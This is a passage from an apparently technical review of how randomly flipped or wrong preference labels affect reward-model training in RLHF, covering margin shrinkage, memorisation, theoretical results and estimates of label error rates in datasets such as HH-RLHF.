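All these results also assume unlimited labels. With finite data, random flips can cause ranking errors too, starting with the closest pairs. Flips shrink the gap between p′ and 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so detecting which response is better in a close pair takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. With 25 labels on pairs of one kind, where 70% of clean labels favour the better response, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time without flips and about 21% of the time when 30% of labels are flipped.

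### Four datasets with flipped labels

The early evidence on real preference data came from Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They randomly flipped labels in four public datasets, then used the data to train reward models from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of its best accuracy that each model kept when they flipped 30% of the labels.

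| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but these percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because a reward model that has learned nothing still ranks half of all pairs correctly. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would mean an accuracy of 55%, and the model would have lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95.4% would mean an accuracy of 67%, with most of the advantage intact. The evidence for the second view is therefore strong on UltraFeedback and LMSYS and weak for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. That model also lost far more there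 than OPT, which is a twentieth of its size, so its extra capacity did not prevent the loss. The chat version of Llama 2 did much better, but Meta had already fine-tuned it partly on HH-RLHF.

The predicted probabilities behaved much as the formula implies. On RewardBench, the probability that the models gave to the better response moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) later directly measured margins shrinking without a matching fall in accuracy. The shift towards 0.5 was fastest for models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more wrong labels to begin with. This would be consistent with the faster shift, since successive rounds of flips multiply their factors of 1 − 2ε. For example, adding 30% flips to a dataset with 20% already reversed gives a combined rate of 38%. Another possible explanation is that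 the true margins were small from the start, since Shen and colleagues also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are often much more alike than in UltraFeedback.

Calibration error also fell. Shen and colleagues computed it by sorting the predictions into bins by predicted probability, comparing each bin's average prediction with the share of labels that agreed, and averaging the differences. For a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the error dropped from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped.

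This drop doesn't support the claim that a model trained on flipped labels stays calibrated, because that claim is about calibration against the flipped training labels, and RewardBench's labels had no added flips. Against RewardBench's labels, a model that started out well calibrated should have become underconfident, with a larger error. The improvement suggests that the original model was overconfident on RewardBench and that the flips happened to offset this. A low error alone also doesn't mean that the model ranks well, since a model that always predicts the average label would have no calibration error, as the paper's appendix points out.

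### A guarantee for short training

Most theory describes a model trained until the loss stops falling, but developers usually stop fine-tuning a language model long before that. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse this early stopping for DPO and related losses. Their setting has only two possible answers, each a single token. The prompts' final-layer representations lie on a sphere in two clusters, and the correct answer depends on the cluster. They checked the assumption about the representations on Llama 3.1 8B, where the lengths varied by less than 1% and the average cosine similarity to the cluster's mean was 0.96.

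The argument is based on DPO's first update. The trained model starts out equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight, 0.5. The update therefore points along the average of the labelled examples, which here is the difference between the two cluster means. A flipped example enters this average with the wrong sign, so random flips multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Im and Li then show that the decision boundary can turn only slightly in later steps if training is short enough. Their result covers less training time as the learning rate or β grows.

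With N examples in d dimensions, they prove that the error rate stays below

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for any flip rate up to ½ minus a term of order ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N / N). Here c is a constant and γ measures how tightly the clusters are concentrated. More examples bring the tolerable flip rate closer to one half, and looser clusters require more examples. At exactly one half, the expected error rate is 50%.

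The theorem explains the robustness but doesn't guarantee it for a real dataset. It requires cos φ to be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 1/5, and tan φ to be at most √(log N), where φ is half the angle between the cluster centres and N is the number of examples. A cosine below 1/5 means a tangent above √24, so log N must exceed 24, which requires more than 26 billion examples.

Im and Li's experiments follow the predicted pattern, although they used far smaller datasets. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B for two passes over sets of test statements from Anthropic, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on statements about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate) than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. The means of the model's representations of the two classes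 were 18.3 apart in the first set and 5.1 apart in the second. Across three Llama models, robustness to flipped labels also increased with this separation.

DPO's logistic loss, a squared loss and a hinge loss all gave similar curves, as expected if training is short enough that only the slope of the loss at zero matters. But the experiments used answers of at most six tokens, so they provide little evidence about ranking long responses that differ in many ways at once.

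### A third of the labels reversed

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias tested noisy labels on free-form responses and at larger scale. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true rewards to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those pairs. In the noiseless version, the response with the higher true reward always won. In the noisy version, which they ran for the two smaller sizes, they drew each label at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

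They then used each trained model to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts and recorded how much true reward this gained. The largest gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A curve of the same form still fitted with noisy labels, though R² fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the 1.7-billion one. This supports the second view, because a reward model that systematically misranked responses would not keep improving the selection. But R² measures how closely the points follow the curve, not how high the curve is, so the fits could be similar even if noise greatly reduced the gain.

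The noise was also the mildest kind, consisting of errors on close pairs, which the loss already allows for. Uniform flips at a rate of 33.6% would have affected obvious comparisons as often as close ones.

Aouad and colleagues expect noise to average out only with more comparisons. In their proof for noisy labels, they compare every pair within a set of responses and score each response by its share of wins, which is a Borda count. As the set grows, the reward lost by choosing by this score goes to zero. In the experiment, however, each response appeared in only one comparison, so any averaging had to happen across different responses with similar features.

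### How a linear model can lose the order

Random label flips can corrupt the ranking even with unlimited data. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this for boosting, a method that classifies by a weighted vote of simple rules. Such a vote is a linear model without an intercept, like a linear reward model, and the theorem covers a class of convex losses that includes the Bradley-Terry loss. For every flip rate between zero and one half, Long and Servedio construct a dataset that some linear model ranks perfectly. After random flips at that rate, the linear model that minimises the loss ranks half of the dataset wrongly.

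The dataset consists of four pairs, two of them identical. The table applies the construction to the Bradley-Terry loss with 10% flips.

| Pair | Labelled difference | Margin at (2.2, 0) | Margin at the minimum, (2.45, 9.27) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-margin pair | (1, 0) | 2.20 (90%) | 2.45 (92%) |
| "Puller" | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.04 (51%) | 0.98 (73%) |
| "Penalizer" (two copies) | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.04 (51%) | −0.14 (47%) |

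Any positive weight on the first feature alone ranks all four pairs correctly. A fully flexible model would give each correct preference the ideal 90% probability. A linear model using only the first feature would need a weight of about 110 to reach 90% on the three subtle pairs, and every flipped copy of the large-margin pair would then add about 110 to the loss. The flips therefore keep the first weight small, and the model can fit the subtle pairs better only through the second feature. On that feature, one subtle pair differs in the opposite direction from the other two and by five times as much as either, so it outweighs them both. Moving the weights from (2.2, 0) to the minimum lowers the expected loss, summed over the four pairs, from 2.35 to 2.25, but reverses the predicted preference on those other two pairs.

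In this case, wrong labels make the model rank responses incorrectly even though the errors follow no pattern. Much as in the first view, a flipped label on a high-leverage pair would add a large loss, and the model avoids that loss by misranking correctly labeled pairs elsewhere.

Long and Servedio also ran experiments with 4,000 examples, 21 yes-or-no features and 10% of the labels flipped. Before the flips, a majority vote over the features would have classified every example correctly. LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, had an average training error of 30%.

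They trace the failure to the restriction to linear models. A linear model has to choose between many errors with a small loss and a few with a large loss, whereas an unrestricted model can make the loss on every error equally small by lowering its confidence everywhere. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, reach the same conclusion and say explicitly that the loss function is not to blame. According to *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015), a sufficiently rich class of models avoids the problem with a standard loss function.

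Stopping training early can also prevent the misranking. Long and Servedio prove that early stopping doesn't prevent it in boosting, but their algorithm changes one weight at a time. Ordinary gradient descent from zero first moves along the sum of the labelled differences, here (1.06, 0.06), which ranks all four pairs correctly. With a step size of 1 on the summed loss, the penalizers stay correctly ranked for about 120 steps, long after the large-margin pair has reached a margin of 2.

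van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove something similar in general: a strong penalty on the squared length of the weight vector makes most standard learners robust to random flips. In that limit the solution matches that of their "unhinged" loss, a straight line. Both remedies keep the margins near zero, where the logistic loss is almost straight and all pairs have nearly equal weight. The price is that pairs with high leverage dominate the sum of labelled differences, so the model learns little from subtle ones.

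### When the direction survives

Even a linear model trained to convergence keeps the right direction if the data has a suitable distribution. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) considers an outcome that depends on the features only through one linear combination, when the analyst assumes the wrong formula for that dependence. Random flips create this situation because the true probability is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(w·d), which still depends only on w·d, but the Bradley-Terry loss assumes σ(w·d).

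Li and Duan prove that the estimate still converges to the right direction, though not necessarily the right scale, under three conditions. The loss must be convex, its expected value must have a proper minimum, and the average of any linear combination of the features, given w·d, must be a linear function of w·d. Features with any elliptically symmetric distribution, such as the normal, meet the third condition.

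For any candidate reward vector v, replacing the margin v·d with its average over pairs with the same w·d can't increase the loss, because the loss is convex. Under the third condition, this average is a multiple of w·d, so some vector along w has a loss no higher than v's.

Long and Servedio's dataset does not meet the third condition. The second feature averages 0.02 when the first is 0.02, but 0 when the first is 1, so no straight line through the origin fits both averages.

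It probably fails for real preference data as well. Xie and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair lie far apart in a reward model's features for safety and general chat but close together for reasoning, which resembles the construction's mixture of obvious and subtle pairs. Freezing the language model and training only the score layer to convergence comes closest to Long and Servedio's case. But their construction works only because the subtle pairs share a feature with the obvious pair, and even a score layer trained this way can often give the subtle pairs a feature of their own when it has thousands of inputs.

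Full fine-tuning is further from that case. It changes the features, so the linear restriction no longer applies, and it usually stops early. Aouad and colleagues, for example, made a single pass over their data. Random flips should therefore mostly reduce the model's margins, and change its ranking only on subtle comparisons with few similar examples. No theorem covers this case, however. A model flexible enough to fit any probability avoids Long and Servedio's result, but it can also fit a single wrong label. This matters because the calculation at the start assumed many labels for each kind of pair, while a real dataset often has only one label per pair.

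## The view that large models memorise wrong labels

According to the third view, large reward models memorise wrong labels. When a pair has only one label, a flexible model can fit that label exactly, whether or not it is correct. Reducing the loss on outliers then need not shrink the margin on clean pairs, as it does in the first view, or lower the model's confidence, as it does in the second. Such a model can reach almost perfect training accuracy, so any harm appears only when it ranks new responses.

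### A separate margin for every pair

The labelled differences of n pairs form the rows of a matrix D, and the margins are Dw. If the rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, the equation Dw = m has a solution for any list of margins m. Some w therefore gives every pair a margin of 10, including the pairs with wrong labels. In the earlier one-feature example, ten outliers lowered the margins of a hundred clean pairs because all 110 pairs depended on one weight. If each pair also differed on a feature of its own, the model could fit all 110 labels.

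A score layer with 2,048 inputs has far too few features to do this for 80,000 pairs. Fine-tuning the whole network provides many more, because for small parameter changes a network behaves roughly like a linear model with one feature per parameter, and a large reward model has billions of parameters. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts early experiments in which standard deep networks fitted entire datasets with randomly assigned labels.

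Some wrong labels are impossible for a reward model of any size to memorise, because it gives each response a single score. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but a flipped label puts C above A. The reward margins for the three labels always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The Bradley-Terry loss on these three pairs is lowest when all three rewards are equal, which leaves no margin on the two correctly labelled pairs. Such cycles can arise when annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, but not when each response appears in only one comparison.

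### How the wrong pairs come to dominate

At the start of training, all margins are close to zero, so all pair weights are close to one half. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the clean pairs supply 95% of the total weight and set the direction of the first updates. As the model learns to rank the clean pairs, their weights shrink, while the mislabelled pairs move to negative margins and gain weight.

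| Margin on clean / wrong pairs | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a wrong pair | Wrong pairs' share of total weight (5% wrong) | Same (20% wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 / 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 / −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 13% | 40% |
| 2 / −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 28% | 65% |
| 3 / −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 51% | 83% |

In the last row, with 5% wrong labels, the clean pairs contribute 0.95 × 0.047 = 0.045 and the wrong pairs 0.05 × 0.953 = 0.048, just over half of the total. The two contributions are equal at a margin of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, which is also the largest margin possible under the second view at this flip rate. A model that could use only features common to all pairs would stop learning at that margin, because the gradients from clean and wrong pairs cancel. A model that can also use features unique to one pair keeps learning, because no other pair's gradient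 cancels the gradient on those features.

Suppose we have 95 clean pairs and 5 wrong ones, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit on a feature shared by all pairs and by one unit on a private feature that no other pair has. Gradient descent from zero, in small steps, soon raises the shared weight past 2.5, and the margins of the wrong pairs fall below −2. These margins then recover slowly, reaching zero after roughly twenty times as many steps. By then the shared weight is about 3.3, which is also the margin a new clean pair would have, since the model has learned nothing about that pair's private feature. Memorising the errors therefore does not harm new pairs here, and even recovers some of the margin that the wrong labels took away. However, the example favours the third view because the private features do not affect any other pair.

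### What the early-learning theorem proves

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that both stages occur in logistic regression. Their data consists of n examples with p features each, in two clusters centred on a unit vector v and on −v, with a small normally distributed spread around each centre. This matches a linear reward model in which the difference between responses A and B lies near v when A is better and near −v when B is better. They replace each label with a random one with probability Δ, so the flip rate is Δ/2.

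If p/n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1 and the spread is small enough, training proceeds as follows with probability approaching 1 as n and p grow. At first, the updates point substantially towards v, and the classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their true labels, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%. Over the same period, the gradient coefficients (which correspond to pair weights) shrink on correctly labelled examples and grow on mislabelled ones. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label.

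As in Im and Li's analysis of short training, the first updates follow an average in which correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Once the classifier has moved towards v, the gradient turns towards directions at right angles to v. With nearly as many features as examples, there are enough of these directions to fit every label, including the wrong ones. The proof of memorisation shows that some flat boundary almost certainly separates the examples by their given labels, and gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually finds one.

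The condition on p/n is hard to meet. At a flip rate of 5%, it requires at least 95 features for every 100 examples, so 2,048 features would be enough for only about 2,150 pairs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a score layer trained alone on a typical preference dataset would memorise the wrong labels. It also gives no figure for accuracy on new examples after memorisation.

Liu and colleagues observed the same order of learning in a neural network trained to classify images with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class for many mislabelled images and later switched to the wrong labels. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic problems, both small and large, fitted the noisy labels slightly before the clean ones. Training used the full dataset at every step, and the paper suggests that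 this can push the network harder to fit each noisy example than each clean one. Noisy labels had a similar lead early in training on images of handwritten digits. A network can fit the majority of labels first only if it can quickly learn the rule behind them. That is probably easier for a reward model, which starts from a language model that already represents much of what makes an answer good, than for a network learning arithmetic from scratch.

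### The decomposition argument

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, make a stronger claim, that standard training "inherently compels the model to memorize noise". They base it on a decomposition of the expected loss:

Expected loss = E[(1 − ρ(x)) · L_clean(x) + ρ(x) · L_noise(x)].

Here ρ(x) is the probability that the label of input x is wrong, L_clean is the loss against the correct label, and L_noise is the loss against a wrong one. They argue that, because minimising the total loss means reducing both terms, the wrong labels dominate the updates wherever ρ(x) is high, and the model overfits them. *CleanRM* (2026) rearranges the same equation and draws the same conclusion.

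The equation is correct, but it doesn't imply memorisation. For two possible labels, it is the same expected loss that gave the shrunken margins in the second view. If the correct label is certain and ρ(x) is 20%, a flexible model minimises the loss by giving the correct label a probability of 80%. Memorisation requires one fixed label per input, but the expectation averages over all the labels the input might have received. If ρ(x) exceeds one half, the model learns the wrong answer as a rule for inputs of that kind, which is a patterned error rather than memorisation. The equation also holds for models of any size, so it cannot explain why a large model would memorise more than a small one.

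The experiments also don't show whether large models memorise wrong labels. Pan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model, using single responses with binary labels rather than pairs. Of the training labels, 20% were wrong. Training ran for up to 600 epochs (passes through the data) but stopped early if 30 epochs passed without improvement. On all three datasets, standard training had a higher test error than the proposed method, which leaves out the most implausible labels.

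Lost confidence could explain the size of the improvement at least as well as memorisation. The method reduced the mean absolute error by 0.17 on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback and by 0.20 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A model that memorised nothing but predicted 0.8 where it should have predicted 1 would have an extra error of 0.20. Accuracy on the flipped training labels would have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper relies on test error.

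Larger language models also didn't make the label errors more harmful. When Pan and colleagues used embeddings from Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, the squared error of standard training fell from 0.087 at 7 billion parameters to 0.078 at 72 billion. This is a weak test of capacity, because the language model was frozen and only the small network on top could memorise labels.

### Memorisation in trained reward models

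Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation directly. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on two human preference datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (about 137,000). For each dataset they trained 25 models on different subsets, so that each pair was used to train 20 models and withheld from the other five. They defined a pair's memorisation as the difference in the average probability of a correct prediction between the models trained on it and those that were not. A pair that the model can rank from general rules scores close to zero.

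The models did memorise their training data. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the models began seeing the same pairs again. In five runs that continued to ten epochs, this pattern persisted until, according to Verhoeven and colleagues, the models had memorised all the data. Validation accuracy had peaked much earlier, after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and had fallen to 63% and 69% after three.

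As expected, a 3-billion-parameter model memorised slightly more than the 1-billion one, though it performed barely better on unseen pairs. Both models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, about 2% of the total for the smaller model. Earlier studies of language models found that such methods lead to less memorisation than full fine-tuning, so an ordinary, fully fine-tuned reward model may well memorise more.

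The study used the original labels and added no flips, so it can't show how many of the memorised pairs were mislabelled. Much of the memorisation seems to have involved correct labels. In both datasets, the models memorised pairs more when users strongly preferred one response, whereas ordinary mistakes should be most common when the two responses are similar in quality. The models also memorised pairs in which the preferred response was unusually short, but still favoured longer and more complex responses on unseen pairs. Some of those short responses were presumably better, so the models memorised useful exceptions one at a time instead of learning when a short response is preferable. Models can therefore memorise a clean pair that contradicts the dominant pattern in the same way as a mislabelled one.

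A training loss near zero doesn't by itself prove memorisation, because a model can also reach it by learning general rules, including bad ones based on surface patterns. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the loss fell rapidly to zero on the pairs with the strongest preferences because the model had learned such patterns in the data.

### Why developers often stop after one epoch

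Developers commonly show a reward model each pair only once. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that training its 6-billion-parameter reward model for several epochs quickly caused overfitting and clearly worsened the validation loss. Annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt. With nine responses, each appears in eight comparisons, so even a single epoch can repeat the same response many times. The researchers put all the comparisons for a prompt in the same batch.

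Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" during a second epoch over the same data and attributes it to high memorisation. Cohere instead trained its reward model in two stages on different data, first on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on about 350,000 better ones.

Repeated passes don't always do this much damage. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that accuracy on held-out pairs didn't fall significantly even after five epochs, though it mostly used models trained for one or two. The three reports differ in data and training methods, so comparing them doesn't show how model size affects overfitting.

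A reward model can still rank responses fairly well after long training on bad labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B for five epochs on graded preferences, with a loss designed for grades. With half the labels replaced at random, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.7%, compared with 84.3% without added noise. The model kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, so either it memorised few of the random labels or memorising them did limited harm.

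### The objection that shared features still move

Defenders of the first view can reply that a wrong label also changes the features that other pairs depend on, and does so even in a single epoch. For a linear reward, an update of step size η on pair j changes the margin of pair i by

η σ(−mⱼ) (dᵢ · dⱼ).

Memorising pair j leaves pair i's margin unchanged only if their labelled differences are orthogonal. In the example with 95 clean and 5 wrong pairs, an update that raises a wrong pair's margin by 0.10 lowers every clean pair's margin by 0.05. For a neural network, the condition is that the dot product of the two margins' gradients is zero, which will rarely be true for responses on similar subjects.

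A single epoch gives the model little opportunity to memorise individual pairs, but wrong pairs still affect shared features. A new wrong pair with a margin of −3 has about twenty times the weight of a clean pair with a margin of 3. But if the margins of clean pairs fall, their weights rise, so later clean pairs undo some of the change. This correction should work well for common kinds of comparison and less well for rare ones, where few clean pairs follow.

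*PaTaRM* (2025) offers some support for this reply. It reports that a Bradley-Terry model's peak accuracy fell steadily as the share of randomly flipped labels rose. The peak is the best result at any point in training, so stopping before the model memorised the flips would not have prevented this decline. The result doesn't establish that outliers distorted the shared features, because random flips also reduce the information in a dataset of fixed size.

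### Accuracy on flipped pairs, margins on clean ones

The first and third views imply different results on the training pairs. A model has memorised deliberately flipped training labels if its accuracy measured against them is high. It has underfitted if its margins on the clean training pairs are smaller than those of the same model trained for equally long without flips. The flips have to be random, since a model could fit patterned errors by learning the pattern.

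Accuracy on flipped pairs also needs a baseline, because some of the original labels were wrong and flipping them makes them right. If a model agrees with 70% of the original labels on held-out pairs, it should agree with about 30% of the flipped labels without memorising any of them. An accuracy of 35% on flipped training pairs would then indicate very little memorisation, and 90% a great deal. A model could also underfit after one epoch and memorise after five, so both measurements are needed at every epoch.

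*PLC-DPO* (2026) reports something close to this test. It describes a version of DPO that estimates how likely each training label is to be flipped. With 20% of the labels flipped, the estimate averaged 0.473 for the flipped pairs and 0.197 for the others. When one flipped pair was compared with one unflipped pair, the flipped pair had the higher estimate 73% of the time. The flipped pairs thus remained partly distinguishable. However, the method also corrects suspect labels during training, which should itself discourage memorisation, so ordinary DPO might fit more of the flipped labels.

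In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tracked a reward model's loss on each training pair over several epochs. Most pairs had a low average loss, but one group had a high loss and low accuracy, so the model had not quickly memorised those labels. However, the researchers identified this group by its loss, not by labels known to be flipped, so it may include difficult pairs with correct labels. Any wrong label that the model memorised early would have been among the low-loss pairs, which they classed as robust.

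## How many real preference labels are wrong, and which ones

A small share of wrong labels can badly distort a reward model if they fall on the clearest pairs or on one kind of prompt, while many more wrong labels on near-ties may have little effect. Choosing between the three views therefore depends on how many real labels are wrong and which ones. The most closely studied dataset is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH), which contains over 170,000 dialogues between people and an AI assistant, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Published estimates of the share of HH labels that are wrong range from 1.2% to 39%.

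### What agreement figures measure

Most discussions start from how often two people give a pair the same label. Shen and colleagues cite 76% agreement for OpenAI's dataset of Reddit post summaries and 73%, from the InstructGPT paper, for responses to general instructions. For HH, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* cites average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled the data.

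An agreement rate of 73% is consistent with several error rates, depending on why labellers disagree. If each labeller errs independently with probability e on every pair, two labellers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), and a disagreement rate of 27% implies an error rate of 16%. If labellers instead guess on 54% of the pairs and never err on the rest, they also disagree 27% of the time, but 27% of the labels are wrong. If the two responses in the guessed pairs are equally good, however, none of the labels is wrong.

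| Labels | Agreement | Error rate if all pairs are equally hard | Error rate if labellers guess on some pairs and never err on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries | 76% | 14% | 24% |
| General instructions | 73% | 16% | 27% |
| HH | 63% | 25% | 37% |

The HH row assumes that researchers and crowd workers are equally reliable. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the crowd workers' labels would be wrong.

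The randomness in the Bradley-Terry model alone could also explain these figures. If every pair had a reward gap of 1.65, two labellers who followed the model exactly would agree 73% of the time. High agreement does not guarantee correct labels either, since two people who both favour long answers will make the same mistakes.

In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare the electronic structures of two crystals and choose the more promising one. They then compared the choices with a numerical score for flat energy bands, a feature that strengthens the interactions between electrons. In the training data, 21% of the votes disagreed with the score, but the researchers estimated that about 5% of the 3,504 labels were reversed, so mistakes could explain at most about a quarter of the disagreement.

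To check this, ten experts judged the same 200 pairs. If two experts' disagreements with the score were independent errors, at rates e₁ and e₂, the experts would disagree with each other on a share e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of the pairs. They disagreed less than this in 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, as would happen if the experts shared a criterion that the score lacks.

Hard pairs can produce the same result even if the experts share no criterion. Two experts who each err 20% of the time should disagree on 32% of pairs if their errors are spread evenly, but on only 20% if all the errors come from guessing on the hardest 40% of pairs. Okabe and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusion on the size of the difference after accounting for difficulty. Their 5% figure also depends on a fitted model, because it counts the labels that the learned reward cannot explain.

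### How estimates for one dataset differ twentyfold

Bukharin and colleagues flag 1.2% of the HH labels as outliers, while Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% are wrong. Neither team knew the correct labels. Each trained a language model with a modified form of DPO and inferred the errors from the model's predictions, but the two teams defined an error differently.

Bukharin and colleagues' method, R3M, can add a correction to a pair's reward margin m, at a cost set by a parameter λ. The best correction is

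max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0},

and a pair counts as an outlier if its correction is positive. This happens only when m is below log(1/λ − 1), or equivalently when the pair weight σ(−m) exceeds λ. For HH, the researchers tried values of λ from 0.75 to 0.85. At 0.75, R3M flags a pair only if the model gives its label a probability below 25%, and at 0.85 the limit is 15%. A wrong label on a close pair will rarely qualify.

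The choice of cutoff alone can account for a twentyfold difference. Suppose a model's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.7 (invented figures). The model then ranks 24% of pairs against their labels, but only 1.1% have margins below −1.10, the cutoff at λ = 0.75. What a cutoff means also depends on the scale of the margins. In DPO, a margin is β times a difference in log-probability ratios, so at β = 0.1 a margin of −1.10 means training has shifted the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of about 60,000 against the label.

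The same caution applies to comparisons between datasets. Bukharin and colleagues flag 10.8% of the Reddit summarisation labels and say this dataset may be noisier than HH, although the agreement figures suggest the opposite. For summarisation, they also tried a λ of 0.65, which flags labels with a probability below 35%. In the invented example, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.65 raises the flagged share from 1.1% to 5.5%. The flagged labels do seem less reliable than the rest, since Claude 3 agreed with them less often.

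Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the total share of wrong labels first and then pick out that many of the least probable ones. If p is the probability that the trained model gives to a label, their formula simplifies to

estimated error rate = 1 − mean(p) · mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ)),

where γ is a setting of their loss, normally 2. If the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the formula returns the flip rate exactly. The researchers assume something close to this, namely that a model that has learned the true reward finds flipped labels extremely improbable.

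That assumption fails for close pairs, where a flipped label still has a probability near one half. Suppose a dataset has no flipped labels, and half of its pairs are ties while the other half have a 90% chance of getting the expected label. Even with a perfectly fitted model, the formula gives an error rate of 17%, which comes entirely from the ordinary spread of probabilities. Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in an HH pair are often very similar, so part of the 25% may also come from this spread.

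The formula did well in tests with deliberately flipped labels, but those tests used datasets whose pairs were easier to tell apart. For one test, the researchers used film reviews and removed pairs with nearly equal sentiment scores. The estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, they were 24% with γ = 2, 31% with γ = 4 and 44% with γ = 8. The estimates were nearly perfect on a version of HH in which GPT-4 responses replaced low-quality ones, but this replacement probably made the better response much easier to recognise.

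The highest estimate for HH, 39%, comes from Pan and colleagues, who used Cleanlab, a program that finds labels contradicted by a classifier's predictions. They list 321,600 samples for HH, nearly twice its number of pairs, and their method models single responses, so Cleanlab seems to have checked whether each response on its own looked preferred or rejected. When both responses in a pair are good, neither label may be clearly right for a single response. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that a small classifier trained to predict preferences was 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate on single responses than on pairs.

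Pan and colleagues estimate an error rate of 48% for SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments, which is close to what guessing would give. Their estimates are much lower for three datasets with numerical ratings, at 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. A classifier that sees one response at a time is better suited to predicting a rating, which describes one response, than a preference, which compares two. The gap between the two groups of datasets therefore probably reflects the type of label as much as the care of the labellers.

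Other cleaning methods don't estimate the error rate. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes one in which the user chooses what share of pairs to treat as wrong, and the method selects those with the smallest reward margins. The paper tests shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reports the best result. Another method counts a label as wrong whenever GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score than the chosen one, so its error rate is the rate of disagreement with GPT-4o.

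### The weakest fifth of HH

*Secrets of RLHF* made an influential early attempt in 2024 to find out which HH labels were wrong. The researchers trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for each pair to get what they called its preference strength. This was 9.16 for a pair in which the preferred response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied one, and 0.0027 for a pair in which both responses asked what kind of running routine the user wanted.

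About 25% of the training pairs had a negative preference strength. The ten models ranked these pairs against their labels even though they had trained on them, so they had not memorised those labels.

The researchers then divided the training data into ten equal parts by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the weakest 20% of the data ranked validation pairs less accurately than random guessing. Those trained on the next 20% were right about half the time. The rest did clearly better, although the model trained on the strongest tenth was not the most accurate. When the researchers reversed the labels of the weakest 20% and trained again, accuracy on the validation set improved.

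This gain shows that the weakest pairs oppose the preferences in the rest of the data, which was already true by construction because a negative preference strength means that a pair's label contradicts what ten models learned from the same dataset. Labels that reflect a consistent minority taste would produce the same result, because a model trained only on them would disagree with the majority, and reversing them would make it agree.

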